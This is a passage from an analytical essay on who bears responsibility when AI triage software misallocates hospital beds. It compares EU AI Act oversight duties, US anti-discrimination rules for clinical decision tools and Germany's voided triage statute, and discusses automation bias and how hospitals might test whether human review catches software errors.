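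The hospital could have tested the software on its own past notes before relying on it. It would have found care workers whose notes recorded no exposure, and could have added a question about exposure to its admission form. The hospital also decides how many patients the doctor handles in an hour and whether she may overrule the software.

The doctor could have asked the nurse, or her family if she was too ill to answer. How much we can blame the doctor for not asking depends on what the others did. If her screen showed "exposure not recorded" and she had ten minutes, she missed a check that any careful colleague would have made. If it showed "not eligible" and three more patients were waiting, she had little reason to suspect an error and little time to find one.

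Longo proposes agreeing on such a division beforehand. Engineers would answer for showing uncertainty accurately, the person at the screen for monitoring and intervening, and the organisation for training, clear roles and continuous evaluation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle that responsibility should match ability and authority supports this. But the shares need not add up to 100 percent, because a doctor who ignored a clear warning is no less at fault if the developer was also careless.

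### What the rules demand, and how to prove it

The rules differ in whether they require a particular result, a proper procedure or only the ability to intervene.

| Rule, and whom it binds | What it demands | Record that would help to prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (developer) | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system | Design documents, and tests in which users did these things |
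| EU AI Act, Article 26 (hospital) | A procedure for oversight and monitoring | Overseers' names, training and authority, monitoring reports and logs |
| US § 92.210(a) (hospital) | A result: no discrimination through the tool | Decisions and outcomes compared between groups |
| US § 92.210(b) and (c) (hospital) | A procedure: reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks | A list of tools and their inputs, with the checks and changes made |
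| German § 5c (doctors), now void | A result, selection by short-term survival alone, and a procedure | Two doctors' separate assessments and the documented decision |

None of the rules still in force requires the operator to show that it followed the allocation guideline. A hospital could have a trained overseer, a working override and complete logs, and still give the nurse's bed to the teacher. To prove that it followed the guideline, the hospital would also have to keep the version in force at the time, the facts about both patients at that point and the reason for ranking one above the other.

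### The European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts special duties on "high-risk" uses, including the triage of emergency patients. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that software for prioritising patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. It remains high-risk when a clinician reviews its output, because the Act treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems rather than a way to avoid that classification. If the software is also a medical device, the rules for medical devices apply as well.

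The draft isn't binding, and the emergency triage category doesn't cover every kind of allocation. A program that chooses which of two emergency patients gets an intensive care bed seems to qualify. Software that ranks people on a transplant waiting list is harder to describe as emergency triage, though it might be high-risk as a medical device.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

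- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For the nurse, the first and third would have mattered most. A doctor who doesn't know that the software treats a blank as "no" cannot interpret "not eligible" correctly, so her right to reverse the output is of little use.

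According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell people that AI assisted in a decision about them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A hospital should be able to say who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene and to whom she passes a problem. Article 26 also requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. If the nurse's family first asks about the bed after eight months, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the log unless another law required it to keep it. The Act does require the hospital to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for life-and-death decisions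 that period should probably be much longer.

As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

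If a developer sells a triage program before the duties start, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. The same rule covers new copies of the unchanged model that hospitals buy later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private hospital could keep using an unchanged 2027 model indefinitely. This gives developers a reason to avoid redesigns, since one that fixed a confusing screen might trigger the full duties.

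Hospitals already have a duty to support their staff's "AI literacy". The July amendment weakened this duty, and hospitals must now take measures to develop this knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training course with an attendance list might therefore satisfy the law, although it would not show that the doctor understood how the software handles blanks.

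### The United States

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. Hospitals may not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

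The rule covers a tool whether or not it is automated, so a hospital cannot avoid it by using a paper version of its algorithm. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives triage flowcharts as an example of a covered non-automated tool. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule does not cover software for scheduling, staffing or supplies, because such software does not support clinical decisions. A program that decides who gets intensive care should clearly be covered, but a hospital might argue that a bed-management program is only a scheduling tool.

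Section 92.210 still closes part of an older gap. Becker argued in *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* (2021) that software for allocating resources fell outside the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate it. Hospitals had to rely on what developers chose to tell them. Section 92.210 covers how a hospital uses the tool.

The duty to look for risks is narrower than the ban on discrimination. A hospital would have to identify a kidney formula that adjusts for race, because race is one of its inputs. The SOFA score uses none of the listed traits, yet it underestimated Black patients' chances of survival. A hospital that searched its software only for those traits could miss this problem, even though the ban would still apply. Comparing predictions with outcomes for each group would give better evidence than a list of inputs.

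Age is also on the list. An American hospital that copied the Dutch age bands would have to identify them and try to reduce the risk of discrimination, and it might be violating the ban outright. An operator who applied the hospital's guideline could then be carrying out an unlawful policy.

The rule is still in force, although a court struck down other parts of the same regulation in October 2025. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, explains that the decision removed only provisions on gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them and was still in the official code in July 2026. The duties to identify and reduce risks have applied since 1 May 2025.

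Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online resources about compliance, which made its intentions unclear. The regulation also doesn't specify how often a hospital must check its tools. According to the National Law Review, whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable depends partly on whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, which may include asking the developer for information, reading the medical literature and analysing complaints. Dated records of these checks would be good evidence that the hospital made an effort, but they wouldn't show that a particular patient was treated fairly.

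### Germany

Germany went furthest in writing the allocation rule itself into law. During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they risked unequal treatment if intensive care ran short. In 2021, the court ruled that the legislature had to act to protect them, and lawmakers could show they had met this duty only by passing a law.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with § 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes. When an infectious disease contributed to a shortage of intensive care, doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. They could not consider disability, age or frailty, or take treatment away from a patient who was already receiving it. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to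 examine the patients independently and agree, and the hospital had to document the decision.

The Dutch age rule would have breached this law. Software could also have undermined the procedure. If both doctors had seen the same computed survival chance before examining the patients, their agreement might have shown only that they both believed the software. The record would have needed to include the assessment each doctor made before seeing the software's estimate.

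Doctors, including two emergency and intensive care doctors from Bremerhaven, challenged the statute, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). They argued that it violated their freedom of conscience and of occupation. The court rejected the conscience claim because they had cited their work in general instead of specific treatment decisions, but it accepted the occupation claim. Choosing how to treat patients is part of a doctor's occupation, and the federal government may restrict it only where the constitution gives it the power to legislate. The court found no such power over triage, although two of the eight judges dissented.

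*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, reports that the court declared § 5c void in a decision of 23 September 2025, published in November. Legally, it is as if the statute had never applied. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) notes that the decision also affects doctors' risk of criminal liability. The statute had permitted only one criterion, which gave doctors who followed it a clear defence and gave prosecutors a clear standard for judging those who did not.

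The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains. The court indicated that the 16 states could pass their own rules, or the federal parliament might act through the law on contracts between doctors and patients. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities urged the states to agree on uniform rules. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, reported fears that a patient's protection would now depend on where they live. Developers have a similar problem, because software that is lawful in one state could be unlawful in another.

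### May a survival score decide who lives?

The 2025 decision was about who may make the rule, so it left open whether ranking patients by their chance of survival is constitutional. The argument against it starts from human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution protects. In 2006, the same court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, and held that the state must protect every life equally, however little of it remains. On this view, a patient with a 58 percent chance of survival has the same claim to live as one with 62 percent, and always choosing the patient with the higher chance treats the other's life as worth giving up. Software seems to make this worse, because it calculates each patient's chance from other people's records.

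Defenders reply that the score compares treatments' chances of success, not patients' worth. The court took a similar view in 2021 when it accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, but it saw a risk that doctors would wrongly take a disability as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive. The hijacking case also differs because the passengers would have died by the state's own act, whereas two patients who need one bed cannot both have it whatever the hospital does.

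The strength of the objection seems to depend on the size of the difference. Suppose 100 hospitals each have one bed and two patients who will die without it.

| Patients' chances with the bed | Survivors if the higher score wins | Survivors if the hospitals draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 50 |
| 62% and 58% | 62 | 60 |

In the first case, 30 more people would die under a lottery, which is very hard to justify to those who would otherwise have survived. In the second, the score saves two more people but denies 100 patients the even chance of a bed they would have had in a lottery. Even that gain is doubtful, since survival estimates are rarely accurate to within four points.

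A guideline can answer much of the objection by treating small differences in score as ties, but someone has to decide how small. A program will always rank 60.1 above 60.0 unless its developer builds in a margin. The size of that margin determines who gets the bed in the closest cases, so it belongs in the published guideline rather than in the program's settings.

Even with a margin, a score can bring back criteria that § 5c required doctors to ignore, because a model trained on past patients may use age or disability to predict survival.

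### Can oversight duties work?

The European approach relies on a person to notice and correct errors, and critics object that people often can't. In the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians, including many with long experience, failed to correct much of it. Requiring a human in the loop may also create the moral crumple zone that the law was supposed to prevent. Longo cites Ben Green's argument that the requirement may encourage people to rubber-stamp the output and shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

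Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system. Over-reliance also stems from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they think the Act does not adequately address these causes. A developer cannot control, for example, how many patients a doctor sees in a night. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty about awareness. A warning in the manual might satisfy an inspector, but a doctor who knows about the bias may still not resist it.

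Poor oversight is partly a result of poor design, and hospitals can test oversight like any other safeguard. Article 14 supports this reading, since it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which takes more than a stop button. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a guideline on applying the article. Longo recommends screens that show conflicting data and the limits of the system's confidence, instead of combining everything into one score or colour. One drone system for disaster triage leaves the judgement of death open. It has a separate violet category for people who may be dead, because it would be unethical to classify someone as dead from a distance.

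In the nurse's hospital, a test could use 40 simulated cases in which the software wrongly denies a care worker priority. Suppose doctors catch 12 of them when the screen shows "not eligible" and 30 when it shows "exposure not recorded". The hospital should adopt the second screen, but doctors would still miss a quarter of the breaches in the test, and probably more on a real night shift. The hospital would need another safeguard, such as software that cannot rank a care worker until somebody has filled in the missing answer.

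The reply to the critics therefore succeeds only if hospitals are willing to act on a bad test result. If doctors keep missing most of the errors whatever the screen looks like, the hospital cannot count their review as protection and should not use the software in that way. The results should also affect who takes the blame. If a hospital's own test showed that doctors missed 28 of 40 errors and it kept the old screen, it could hardly claim that the doctor who missed the next one was unusually careless.
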